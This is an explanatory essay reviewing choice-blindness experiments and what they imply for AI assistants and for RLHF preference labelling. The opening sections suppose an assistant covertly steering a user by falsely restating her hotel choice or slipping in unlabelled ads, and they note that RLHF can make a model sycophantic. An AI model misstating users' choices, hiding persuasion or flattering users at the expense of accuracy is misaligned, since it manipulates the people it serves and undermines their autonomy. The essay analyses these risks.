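# Choice blindness and covert steering by conversational AI

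## What choice blindness is and why it matters for AI assistants

Choice blindness is a person's failure to object when someone presents a different option as the one they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues named the effect in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). In their experiment, they secretly swapped photographs of faces, and participants usually explained why they had preferred the face they had turned down.

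The finding raises two questions about AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which people consult about purchases, plans and personal problems. The first is whether an assistant could replace or reshape a user's preference without the user noticing, since it repeats back to users what they want. The second is whether the judgements that users and paid workers make about assistants' answers are reliable enough for developers to train on, as they do now.

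Suppose a traveller compares two hotels with an assistant's help and writes that she prefers hotel A, the quiet one outside the centre. Several messages later, the assistant writes "since you preferred hotel B", offers to look for rooms there, and asks what appealed to her about it. She replies that she likes being close to the restaurants, and books hotel B.

In a laboratory this would be a swap trial, in which the experimenter secretly replaces the participant's choice or answer with another. If the traveller had written back at once that she chose A, researchers would record a concurrent detection. If she had mentioned the change only when a researcher later asked whether anything had seemed odd, they would record a retrospective detection. If she had noticed straight away but kept quiet, that would be covert detection. People have ordinary reasons for keeping quiet. A questionnaire in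 *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) offered participants explanations such as thinking they had pressed the wrong key, blaming the computer, and not caring.

Choice blindness is defined by what people report, so a participant who says nothing counts as "blind" whether or not she noticed the swap. The rate of detection can therefore depend a good deal on how researchers measure it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised experiment with 32 people in Singapore, who objected on only 17% of swap trials. Yet 12 of them objected at least once, and another 12 mentioned the swaps when the researchers asked afterwards about problems with the task, so three quarters of the participants reported something. Such later reports are hard to interpret, because a participant may have noticed the swap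 at the time and kept quiet, or the question may have made her suspicious.

The traveller's remark about restaurants is an example of confabulation, which means giving sincere reasons that cannot be the real ones. She may well like restaurants, but that cannot be why she chose hotel B, because she did not choose it. Discussions of confabulation usually concern patients, such as people with the memory disorder Korsakoff's syndrome, whose statements are so far from the facts that anyone can check them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, point out that confabulation is much harder to establish in healthy people, because their explanations sound reasonable and nobody knows what a genuine report of a mental process should look like. A swap trial avoids part of this difficulty because it asks people to explain a choice they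 never made.

### Explaining a choice without knowing its causes

Even before the experiments with faces, researchers suspected that people explain their choices fluently without knowing what caused them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed the evidence and added several small studies. In the best known, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have played a part, almost everyone denied it.

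Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their reactions by drawing on a general theory of what makes people like or dislike such things, and naming whatever plausible cause it supplies, rather than by consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. The position of a pair of stockings on a table is not part of anyone's theory of quality, so people would not name it as a reason. If this is right, people who never had the experience should give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Another of the studies, in which 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, fits that prediction. The researchers cut one or both of two descriptive passages from some copies, which had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who had read a description of a baby's messy crib said it had heightened the impact, and students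 who saw the passage only afterwards predicted an effect of almost exactly the same kind.

Nisbett and Wilson cautioned that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also noted that an influence such as position may have tipped a decision without being its main cause, in which case a participant who named something else was not entirely wrong. They added that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

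*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stockings study, argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that ignorance of the causes is no evidence that people cannot introspect on the process. The strongest evidence that people can introspect on how they choose comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), who ran five studies with 1,144 people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. In the main studies, participants made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films that varied on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. For the average participant, reported and actual weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 in the study of films (1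 would be perfect agreement). Participants also described their own decision process more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

Much of this is compatible with the stockings study. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report correctly on influences that are conspicuous and plausible, and every attribute in a list describing a home is both. The advantage over observers is harder to reconcile with their view that even correct reports come from general theories and not from introspection. Present evidence suggests that people often know which features they weighed but often miss influences they would not think to consider. Neither result shows whether people would object if someone misstated the choice itself.

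People make similar misjudgements about what they want from AI. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of emails and say which they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important consideration, but their choices were predicted by the effort of writing an email, not by its urgency. A rule based on their behaviour predicted only slightly more of the choices (61.3%) than one based on their stated priorities (57.7%).

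### Preferences that form while someone is asking

People may misreport the causes of a preference they already have, but sometimes they may have no settled preference to report. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, so how the question is asked helps shape it.

The classic demonstration is a set of experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, including one on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* describes a typical pair of bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet would earn an average of nine chips per play. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they had to name their lowest selling price for each bet, 87% of those who had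 chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

These gamblers preferred the safe bet when they chose between the two, but put a higher price on the risky one. Slovic attributes the reversal to the way each question directs attention. People who set a price tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people who choose give more weight to the chances of winning. Economists suspected a flaw in the experiments and tried to eliminate the effect with larger stakes and clearer instructions. It persisted in most of these attempts, but disappeared in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

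Calling a preference "constructed" can sound more informative than it is. *Values and preferences*, a review of the concept, observes that if the word means only that context affects a preference, then every preference is constructed, because context affects nearly every part of judgement. For choice blindness, it is more useful to consider how far a preference is constructed. A traveller who has stayed at hotel A and loved it has plenty to weigh against the assistant's false sentence, while one who formed her liking for the hotel as she typed may have very little.

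### Swapping, reshaping and persuading

An assistant could move a user from A to B in several ways, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

In the hotel case the assistant makes a preference swap, replacing what the user said she wanted with something else and presenting it as hers. The swap need not be deliberate: an assistant that lost track of a long conversation could produce the same sentence as one whose operator earned a commission from hotel B. Assistants also have good reason to go beyond what users write. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) found that people conveyed their preferences to an AI less effectively through written prompts than through choices, and that as few as two observed choices predicted what they wanted as well as a prompt did. An assistant that infers unstated preferences will sometimes present them to users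 as their own, and some of those inferences will be wrong.

Gradual reshaping changes people's preferences without any false statement about the past. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) includes a study in which people had five-minute conversations with an AI over 28 days. Preference for an AI as a partner in personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and preference for a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The participants revised their view of what the AI could do and came to want it somewhat more often, as people do when they acquire a taste for a new food. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue from research on constructed preferences that such changes are unavoidable, because even asking people what they want affects what they want. They propose that developers should govern how a system changes its users' preferences over time as well as how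 well it satisfies them. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how large the changes are in practice.

Open persuasion is also different. If the assistant says that hotel B is better value and explains why, the traveller knows that it is trying to persuade her. Even if she changes her mind, for good reasons or bad, she still knows what she originally wanted.

Covert steering, by contrast, means moving a user towards an option while hiding the attempt. Methods include deliberate swaps and disguised advertisements. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that companies could easily use chatbots for advertising that users do not recognise. The commercial incentive is clear, since ChatGPT has one billion monthly users, according to Swissinfo. Its developer, OpenAI, has promised to label advertisements clearly, keep them separate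 from ChatGPT's answers and not let them affect the answers' quality.

Choice blindness experiments are directly relevant only to preference swaps. They are relevant to reshaping to the extent that people who accept a swapped choice later come to prefer it, and they don't measure how well an assistant can argue.

### How labels and ratings train an assistant

Nobody can write down a rule that scores how good an answer is, but people can tell a better answer from a worse one much more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains how developers use such comparisons in the method of that name (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people are predicted to prefer.

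The process starts with a pair of responses to the same prompt. A labeller, often a paid worker, reads both and marks the better one, and the record of this judgement is called a preference label. Some projects let labellers indicate how much better the preferred response is, for example on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the answer to which response won. They then use a large collection of labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Training pushes it to score the preferred response in each pair above the rejected one, and the difference between the two scores is the reward margin. In the last stage, the assistant writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. No person needs to read these new responses because the reward model replaces the labellers. It passes on to the assistant whatever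 it learned from them, including mistakes.

Ordinary users supply judgements too. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two responses and asked which is better, and many applications put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside an answer. Lambert notes that some companies train on this feedback directly while others use it only to compare models. Developers can also have a language model, called an LLM judge, compare responses in place of a person. A serious effort to collect human labels can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

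A preference label records only that a labeller preferred one response to another, and both may be wrong. Labellers also tend to favour qualities they would not list among their criteria, such as length or agreement with their own views. Training on such labels can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users or please them at the expense of accuracy.

Choice blindness raises a more basic doubt about whether the labeller had a firm judgement at all. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped labellers' choices, and 91% of the swaps went unreported. This suggests that if a developer asks labellers to explain their choices in order to catch careless ones, the explanations may be persuasive whether or not the labellers were careful. The result does not show that existing labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the responses in normal labelling work.

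## Swapped faces and invented reasons, 2005 to 2010

The method of secretly swapping a person's choice comes from card magic. For the 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues consulted a magician, then recruited 120 people for what they described as a study of choice and facial attractiveness.

### The card trick

The experimenter held up two black-and-white photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one she found more attractive. On trials where the researchers wanted an explanation, the experimenter laid both cards face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked her why she had picked it. On swap trials, each photograph had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other face. The experimenter slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, so the participant received a card from the side she had pointed to, but it showed the face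 she had not chosen. She could not see either face for about two seconds.

Each participant judged 15 pairs of faces, and the seventh, tenth and fourteenth were swap trials. The researchers asked for reasons on these three trials and on three ordinary ones, in which participants received the face they had chosen. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked. The researchers also used two sets of swapped pairs, which independent raters gave average similarity scores of 5.7 and 3.4 out of 10.

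After excluding two people who saw through a badly performed trick, the researchers had 354 swap trials. Participants objected at the time on 46 of them, or 13%. Even those who had unlimited time and saw the less similar faces objected on no more than 27%. Participants with unlimited time detected more swaps, but those with five seconds detected no more than those with two. The detection rate did not depend on which set of faces people saw, which the researchers took as a sign that the effect was robust. However, the two sets did not differ much in similarity, and raters disagreed a good deal about how similar the faces were.

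Adding later reports brings the total to 26%. After the task, interviewers asked increasingly specific questions, beginning with what participants had thought of the experiment and whether anything had seemed odd. These opening questions produced only one retrospective detection. The interviewers eventually explained the swaps and asked whether participants had noticed any. Those who said yes looked through the pictures and picked out the ones they suspected. The total includes correct picks by people who also picked pictures that had not been swapped.

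The two figures differ because 13% counts only objections that people raised unprompted, while 26% includes people who had just learned that swaps took place. Johansson and colleagues preferred not to ask about swaps during the task because people rarely make such checks in everyday conversation. They had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps immediately if asked to look for them. Like those participants, people chatting with an AI assistant are not usually looking for swaps.

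People who caught one swap also tended to become suspicious and watch for more. The researchers therefore recalculated the detection rates without the trials that followed a participant's first detection, and the overall rate fell.

The effect also occurs without sleight of hand. Before the card experiment, the same researchers ran three small studies in which a computer swapped the two pictures while participants moved the cursor towards their choice. A brief flash of the screen hid the change. Participants detected 19% of swaps between abstract patterns, 32% between female faces and 37% between male faces. In the study of male faces, eye tracking confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

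*From Change Blindness to Choice Blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) reported computer experiments with patterns and faces. In a memory test at the end, participants often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen.

### Most people think they would notice

Before revealing the trick, the interviewers in the card experiment described a hypothetical study in which researchers secretly swapped the faces people chose. They asked participants who had voiced no suspicion whether they would notice such a swap. Of those who had missed every swap, 84% said they would, compared with about 87% in the earlier computer studies. The researchers called this "choice blindness blindness". Many participants were surprised or disbelieving when they learned what had happened. A user's confidence that she would notice an assistant misstating her choice is therefore weak evidence that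 she would.

The researchers also used this result to defend their findings. In his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness*, Johansson (2006) argues that it would be very odd for people to notice a swap, say confidently that they would notice one, and then feign surprise and lie about it. This argument makes widespread deliberate deception unlikely, but it is less effective against milder cases, such as a participant who had a moment's doubt, assumed she was mistaken and thought no more about it.

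### Comparing real and invented reasons

To find out whether people falter when they defend a choice they never made, Johansson and colleagues had three raters score the explanations without knowing which came from swap trials. They rated emotionality (how engaged the speaker seemed), specificity (how much detail she gave) and certainty (how confident she sounded) from 1 to 5. Average scores were near the middle of each scale, and none differed significantly between swap trials and ordinary ones. Participants were no more likely to laugh or fail to give a reason on swap trials. The one difference was that they questioned their own motives more often on swap trials, but still in only 5% of explanations.

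These explanations were short, averaging 33 characters on ordinary trials and 38 on swap trials, which made differences between them hard to detect. In a 2006 follow-up with 80 new participants, Johansson and colleagues therefore also collected longer ones. In one condition they asked for reasons as before and received about 20 words on average. In the other, the experimenter spent up to a minute nodding, smiling and asking what else the participant had thought of, which raised the average to 97 words. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those trials and a few unusable recordings, the researchers had 163 explanations of swapped choices to compare with 228 of real ones.

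They counted more than 30 features of the language, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "I think", pauses, pronouns, word length and the variety of the vocabulary. Other researchers had used some of these features to identify lies. Only two measures differed, and only in the longer explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005, and neither was large enough to be convincing after so many comparisons. A separate analysis using a computer model of word meanings also found no difference.

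The researchers acknowledged that failing to find differences does not prove there are none. But they used the same methods to find more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so the methods could detect differences in this material. The two small differences are in the direction one would expect if traces of the original preference survived, since people named fewer features of a face they had rejected and used fewer kind words about it. A larger study might confirm these differences, but they would still be far too small to help a developer tell from a labeller's explanation whether she had really made the choice she was explaining.

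### A reason that fits only the wrong face

Most of the reasons people gave, such as "she has a nice face", would suit either photograph. Occasionally, though, a reason can refer only to the swapped face. Suppose a participant chooses a blonde woman, receives the picture of a dark-haired one, and says she chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair cannot be why she chose the blonde, so she must have taken the reason from the picture in her hand.

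Johansson and colleagues counted a reason as belonging to one face only if all three raters agreed. They also found reasons that fit only the face the participant had originally chosen. One participant accepted a picture of a solemn woman without objection, then said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Such cases are evidence that people sometimes retain their real reasons even when they accept the wrong outcome. Explanations that fit both faces can't be classified with confidence, so nobody knows what share of them people invented.

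### Jam and tea in a supermarket

Faces might be a special case, because people tend to see them as a whole and may struggle to describe how they differ. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) therefore tested taste and smell. The researchers set up a stand in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, posed as independent consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, and recruited 180 customers aged 16 to 80.

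Each jar on the stand was two containers glued together at the base, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper to hide the join. Each jar held both of the jams being compared, one at each end. A customer tasted a spoonful from the first jar and rated it, then did the same with the second. While one experimenter asked her for the ratings, the other closed each jar and quietly turned it upside down. When she named her favourite and took another spoonful from the same jar, she was tasting the jam she had rejected. The experimenters then asked why she preferred it. They tested tea the same way, except that customers smelled it. Everyone did one test with jam and one with tea, and the experimenters made the swap in one of the two.

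Customers objected at once on 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. On a further 6 to 7%, they said at the end that they had noticed the swap. On about 12%, they remarked that the second sample was different, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising that it was the other product. The researchers counted these remarks as detections too, which brought the totals to about a third for both jam and tea. That count was generous, since the same jam can taste different on a second spoonful.

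The researchers had matched the products roughly for colour and consistency, but some pairs differed greatly in flavour or smell. The least similar were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and teas that smelled of mango and of Pernod, an aniseed spirit. Customers detected significantly more swaps with these pairs than with the most similar ones, but they still objected immediately to no more than a fifth and detected fewer than half in all. Similarity can therefore affect detection, although the face experiment showed no such effect.

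Hall and colleagues asked customers how easy it had been to tell the products apart, and the average ratings were 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. Customers who missed a swap did not differ significantly from those who had no swap, either in these ratings or in their confidence in their choice, although the difference in ratings for tea fell just short of significance. This is evidence against the possibility that customers missed swaps because they couldn't tell the products apart, but the ratings show only how easy customers thought the task was. A blind test in which customers had to identify each product would have been stronger evidence.

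The researchers also promised half of the customers that they could take home the product they chose, expecting this to make them more attentive. The promise made no difference to how often customers detected jam swaps, but they detected far fewer tea swaps with a gift (19.6%) than without one (46.3%). Hall and colleagues suspected that customers without a gift had claimed to notice more than they did, but also considered that a gift might make people less willing to criticise. Both explanations concern what people were willing to report, so even in a supermarket the measured detection rate may depend on more than whether people notice the swap.

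The study extended choice blindness to other senses and to a familiar kind of decision made by grocery shoppers. It also removed the labels that shoppers normally use to identify what they have chosen. A hotel or laptop usually has a name, and a user who remembers it can check an assistant's claim against it. But labels may not fully protect users. Hall and colleagues mentioned another experiment, then unpublished, in which people chose between products described by lists of features, such as a laptop's price and battery life, and missed extensive changes to the lists when they discussed their choice.

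### Do invented reasons show that people lack access to real ones?

Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm and that truthful accounts of our reasons need special evidence. In his thesis, Johansson drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to suggest that confabulation might happen because participants interpret their own behaviour much as an observer would. They would notice that they had reached for the card, infer that they wanted it, and look for a sensible reason why. He acknowledged that people can also deliberate consciously and remember some of what they told themselves.

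The case of the dark-haired woman shows only that someone can give a reason for a choice when that reason played no part in it. To conclude that she has no access to her real reasons, one must also assume that she had definite reasons, that she still knew which face she had chosen, and that she explains her real choices the same way.

A participant who was nearly indifferent between the faces may not have had definite reasons for her choice. But *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) suggests that most participants were not choosing at random. In that later experiment, 40 people chose from the same pairs of faces twice. When there had been no swap, they chose the same face again 93.3% of the time, and on average they rated it about one and a half points higher than the other on a ten-point scale. Memory may have contributed to this consistency, since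 they had explained and rated their first choice before making the second. A preference can also be consistent without being strong. Even so, participants missed about two thirds of the swaps. In the supermarket experiment, customers who detected a jam swap had tended to see a bigger difference in quality between the two jams, but the same was not true for tea. Weak preferences probably account for some undetected swaps, but there is little reason to think they account for all of them.

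A participant might also change her mind. Grassi and colleagues note that people may do this when the options are similar or they are unsure of their choice. On seeing the face she rejected, she may decide she likes it after all and say why. Her explanation would then truthfully describe what she likes now and be wrong only about which face she chose a few seconds earlier.

Forgetting a choice is different from being unable to introspect on it. The participant may have known exactly why she preferred the blonde woman, then forgotten which face she had pointed to. The trick gave her good grounds to trust the card over her memory. As Grassi and colleagues point out, insisting on her original choice would have meant questioning how the physical world works. An assistant's false statement has no such physical backing, and the user can often check it by scrolling up. Because the 2008 memory test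 came after participants had accepted the swap, it can't show whether they had already forgotten their choice or misremembered it because they accepted the swap.

Similar explanations can have different origins, so the resemblance between people's explanations of swapped and real choices does not by itself show that they invented their reasons for the real ones. Johansson and colleagues cited research on lying in which untrained people did little better than chance at telling true statements from false ones. Specialised software was only 60 to 65% accurate, but this does not mean that the true statements were lies. Participants studied by Morris and colleagues also reported very accurately how much weight they had given to each feature of a home, which would be hard to explain if people invented all their reasons.

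Participants may have been reporting their original reasons on both kinds of trial, which would explain why the explanations were so alike. Johansson and colleagues considered this and rejected it as strained, because the reasons often suited the swapped face well and some could not have applied to the original one. Their objection is persuasive for those cases but weaker for the many reasons, such as nice eyes, that would suit almost anyone.

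In a commentary published with the 2006 analysis, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London argued that the choice of a face was too unimportant to reveal much about introspection in general. They suggested that when an action appears to have the wrong result, people may find it easier to make up a reason than to accept that something has gone wrong. They also thought that some participants might suspect a mismatch but be unwilling to say so. Grassi and colleagues later found evidence for this.

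In their reply, the Lund researchers said that many people have strong opinions about attractiveness, and pointed to the supermarket study as a more natural test. They concluded, more cautiously than in 2005, that people may sometimes confabulate about some forms of decision. They conceded that neither choosing a face nor choosing a jam was a truly important decision. Moore and Haggard had said they would be convinced if the same effect were found when people made decisions about moral issues.

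## Swapped moral and political answers, and whether the change lasts

Moore and Haggard had asked for evidence from moral decisions, and six years later the Lund researchers published some in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012). They recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave them a short survey of moral opinions. About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm innocent people can be permissible. The rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

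### Arguing for the opposite moral view

Each participant rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). The survey took up two pages on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper on the first page hid a second set of statements with the opposite meaning. When the participant folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. The experimenter then asked her to turn back to the first page, read three of her answers aloud and explain them. Her ratings had not changed, but two of the three statements now had the opposite meaning. If she had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email, she now appeared to agree that it should be allowed to.

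Participants immediately objected to 33.8% of the reversed principles and 48.6% of the reversed issues. Including the reversals they reported only later, the totals were 44.4% and 50.0%. Immediate objections to swapped faces and jam were only 13 to 14%, so people may catch changes to their moral opinions more often than changes to their tastes, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. Still, 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Those who objected blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Hall and colleagues had hoped that this explanation would make corrections easy, since everyone has made a mistake on a form.

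Participants were more likely to object to a reversal the further their rating was from the neutral midpoint, especially on current issues. But they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Hall and colleagues pointed out that the role of opinion strength is hard to isolate, because reversing an extreme rating also changes it more. A 9 becomes a 1, while a 6 becomes only a 4, and the bigger change may have been easier to notice. People who described their moral opinions as strong in general caught no more reversals than other participants.

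The explanations participants gave next are better evidence of confabulation than most of the explanations about faces, because an argument for monitoring email fits only one of the two options, while a remark about nice eyes could fit either face. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which statements the researchers had reversed, and judged where each participant stood on the nine-point scale. For undetected reversals, their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the false position. The more strongly people appeared to agree with the reversed statement, the more strongly they tended to argue for it. In all, 53% of participants gave at least one explanation that all three raters took as support for the opposite of the participant's original view.

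Hall and colleagues thought it too drastic to conclude that people who accept a reversal had no real opinion to begin with, because that would mean about half of Swedes had no articulated view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. But they had not yet measured how stable the opinions were when nobody interfered with them.

### From single answers to a voting intention

A false answer on one issue matters more if it changes a larger decision. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested this in the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 general election, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. They asked 160 people in Malmö and Lund to mark their voting intention on a 100 mm line, where each end meant certain support for one coalition. Participants then rated their agreement with 12 policies the coalitions disagreed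 on, such as raising the petrol tax.

The experimenter watched each of 113 participants fill in the survey and wrote a second set of answers that favoured the other side. He hid these answers, which had glue on the back, under his notebook. When the participant returned the survey, he put the notebook down on top of it, and the false answers stuck over the real ones. On average he altered 6.8 of the 12 answers, moving each by about 36 mm on a 100 mm scale. Participants explained about four of the altered answers and corrected 22% of those. Nearly half corrected none, and only one person suspected that the experimenter had tampered with her survey. People who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, corrected no more answers than others did.

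The experimenter then laid a colour-coded sheet over the answers and counted with the participant how many favoured each coalition. The total favoured the wrong side for 92% of this group, all of whom accepted it as their own. Hall and colleagues acknowledged that this followed almost automatically, because anyone who had accepted the individual answers could see that the sum was right. When participants marked the voting line again, their marks had moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the false total. In a control group of 47 people with unaltered answers, the average movement was 1.7 mm.

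Hall and colleagues emphasised that 48% of participants with altered answers were open to changing sides, when polls classed only about 10% of the electorate as undecided. That 48% combines the roughly 10% of participants who switched coalitions, the 19% who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, the 6% who went from being undecided to supporting one, and the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only about 35% therefore changed category. The comparison with the polls is also loose, because about 18% of these participants were undecided before their answers were altered, and pollsters do not give people false information about themselves.

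A mark on a line is also only indirect evidence of how someone will vote. The researchers explained the trick as soon as the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the changes would have lasted until polling day. Around half of those who did not move their mark said they had ignored the total because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Those loyalties might matter more than a survey when people actually vote.

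Other political studies have found that people accept altered answers without changing their overall judgement. *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments run in the weeks before the 2016 presidential election. Participants compared Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "experienced" and "trustworthy", by marking a line between their pictures. The researchers moved many of the marks towards the middle, so that people with a clear favourite appeared to be moderates. In the first experiment, with 122 people at a presidential debate and in New York parks, participants corrected 12% of the altered answers they discussed. When the experimenter told them that most of their answers were "open-minded", 94% justified the description. One man who had strongly favoured Trump said he did not really stand for either candidate. Yet when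 participants rated how competent the candidates were as leaders, the gap between Clinton and Trump was as wide as in the control group.

A second experiment, with 498 people online, gave the same result. Supporters of Clinton and of Trump justified their supposed open-mindedness at nearly the same rate (71% and 73%), and both groups still clearly preferred their own candidate. People may have accepted the label more readily because "open-minded" is a compliment, and the researchers accept that people might have responded differently to "wishy-washy".

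The online participants corrected 41% of the altered answers, far more than the people who filled in a paper survey. The online instructions asked them to check their answers, which probably made them more attentive. Strandberg and colleagues also suggest that people are used to websites malfunctioning but don't expect ink on paper to change. Users may be just as ready to blame an AI assistant for an altered answer.

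In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study of an Argentine election, participants also accepted altered answers without changing their voting intentions. The Swedish result may have depended on how much the researchers altered. The altered answers placed Swedish participants in the opposing camp, but American participants only in the centre. The Swedish data give this explanation some support, since voting intentions moved more when the false total was more lopsided, but the correlation was modest (0.28).

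### Choosing and answering again

Johansson and colleagues tested whether people come to prefer a false answer or only go along with it for a few minutes. In their experiment, people chose from the same pairs of faces twice, with no swaps the second time. Participants chose their original face again 93.3% of the time after ordinary trials, but only 56.6% of the time after swaps. When they had missed the swap, they did so only 43.8% of the time, so more often than not they now chose the face they had first rejected. At the end, they rated every face separately. On average, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points out of ten higher than the rejected one after ordinary trials, but only 0.2 points higher after swaps, mainly because they now liked the rejected face more.

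People can come to like a face by looking at it for longer, and the swap gave them extra time with the one they had rejected, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 new participants. Half experienced swaps as before. The others looked at the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had not picked it. Those who only looked chose their original face again 78.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% after a swap, so extra viewing time cannot explain the whole effect. The experiment could not establish whether people's preferences changed because they believed they had chosen the face or because they had explained why they liked it.

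Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, separated these two possibilities. They ran the experiment with 140 people and then again with 232, most of them in their early twenties. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals on a 100-point scale. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the midpoint, and the experimenter went over these and two unaltered answers with them. Half of the participants only read out each answer and said what it meant, while the other half also explained why they held that view. Participants could press a button to change an answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

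In the first experiment, unaltered answers moved by only one or two points on average over the week, which is evidence that the participants had real opinions. When people accepted a false answer and were asked again minutes later, about 70% of their new answers were on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original. A week later the figure was 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered answers. Combining the experiments, the researchers estimated that after a week people had moved about 10 points towards a false answer they had only acknowledged, and about 20 points towards one they had also explained.

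These estimates leave out everyone who corrected the false answer. In the first experiment, people who did not correct it were already less confident in their original answer, averaging 56 out of 100 compared with 70 for those who did. Comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones is fairer, because the software picked at random which answers to alter. By that measure, opinions shifted by 12 to 13 points after a few minutes and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. These smaller figures better estimate the average effect of an attempted swap, since they include people who corrected the false answer. Strandberg and colleagues compared their larger figures with a canvassing study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by around 10 points.

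The effect of explaining a false answer is less certain than it first appears. When people accepted a false answer, explaining it added about 10 points to the immediate shift in both experiments. Across all altered answers, including those people corrected, explaining added only about 3 points, which was not statistically significant in either experiment. People who had to explain their answers also corrected slightly more of the altered ones, so those who still accepted a false answer may have held weaker opinions than people who accepted one without explaining it.

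Political involvement made no difference to how often people corrected the swapped answers, but people who did better on three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers corrected more of them. The researchers could not say whether these people remembered their original answers better or had thought their opinions through more carefully.

There is little evidence on whether such changes last beyond a week, and some evidence that they can fade sooner. Strandberg and colleagues report that in the Singapore experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, preferences for faces shifted soon after the swaps but showed no effect a week later. The longest follow-up used a related method. Johansson and colleagues describe research in which Tali Sharot and her colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would appear too briefly to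 read, then asked them to choose one. The screen showed only nonsense symbols. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen, and some of the change remained up to three years later. However, experiments of this kind tend to find small effects, and the participants had not made a real choice that the false one could replace.

Most recently, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) extended this work to religion. In the three studies reported in *I once was blind*, they reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. A substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. The alterations shifted religious attitudes measured afterwards by more than one standard deviation, which psychologists consider a large effect, but the size of the effect doesn't indicate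 how long it lasts. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to detect the swaps. Religion is central to many people's sense of who they are, so the importance of a belief may not be enough to protect it.

### How an accepted answer could become a real preference

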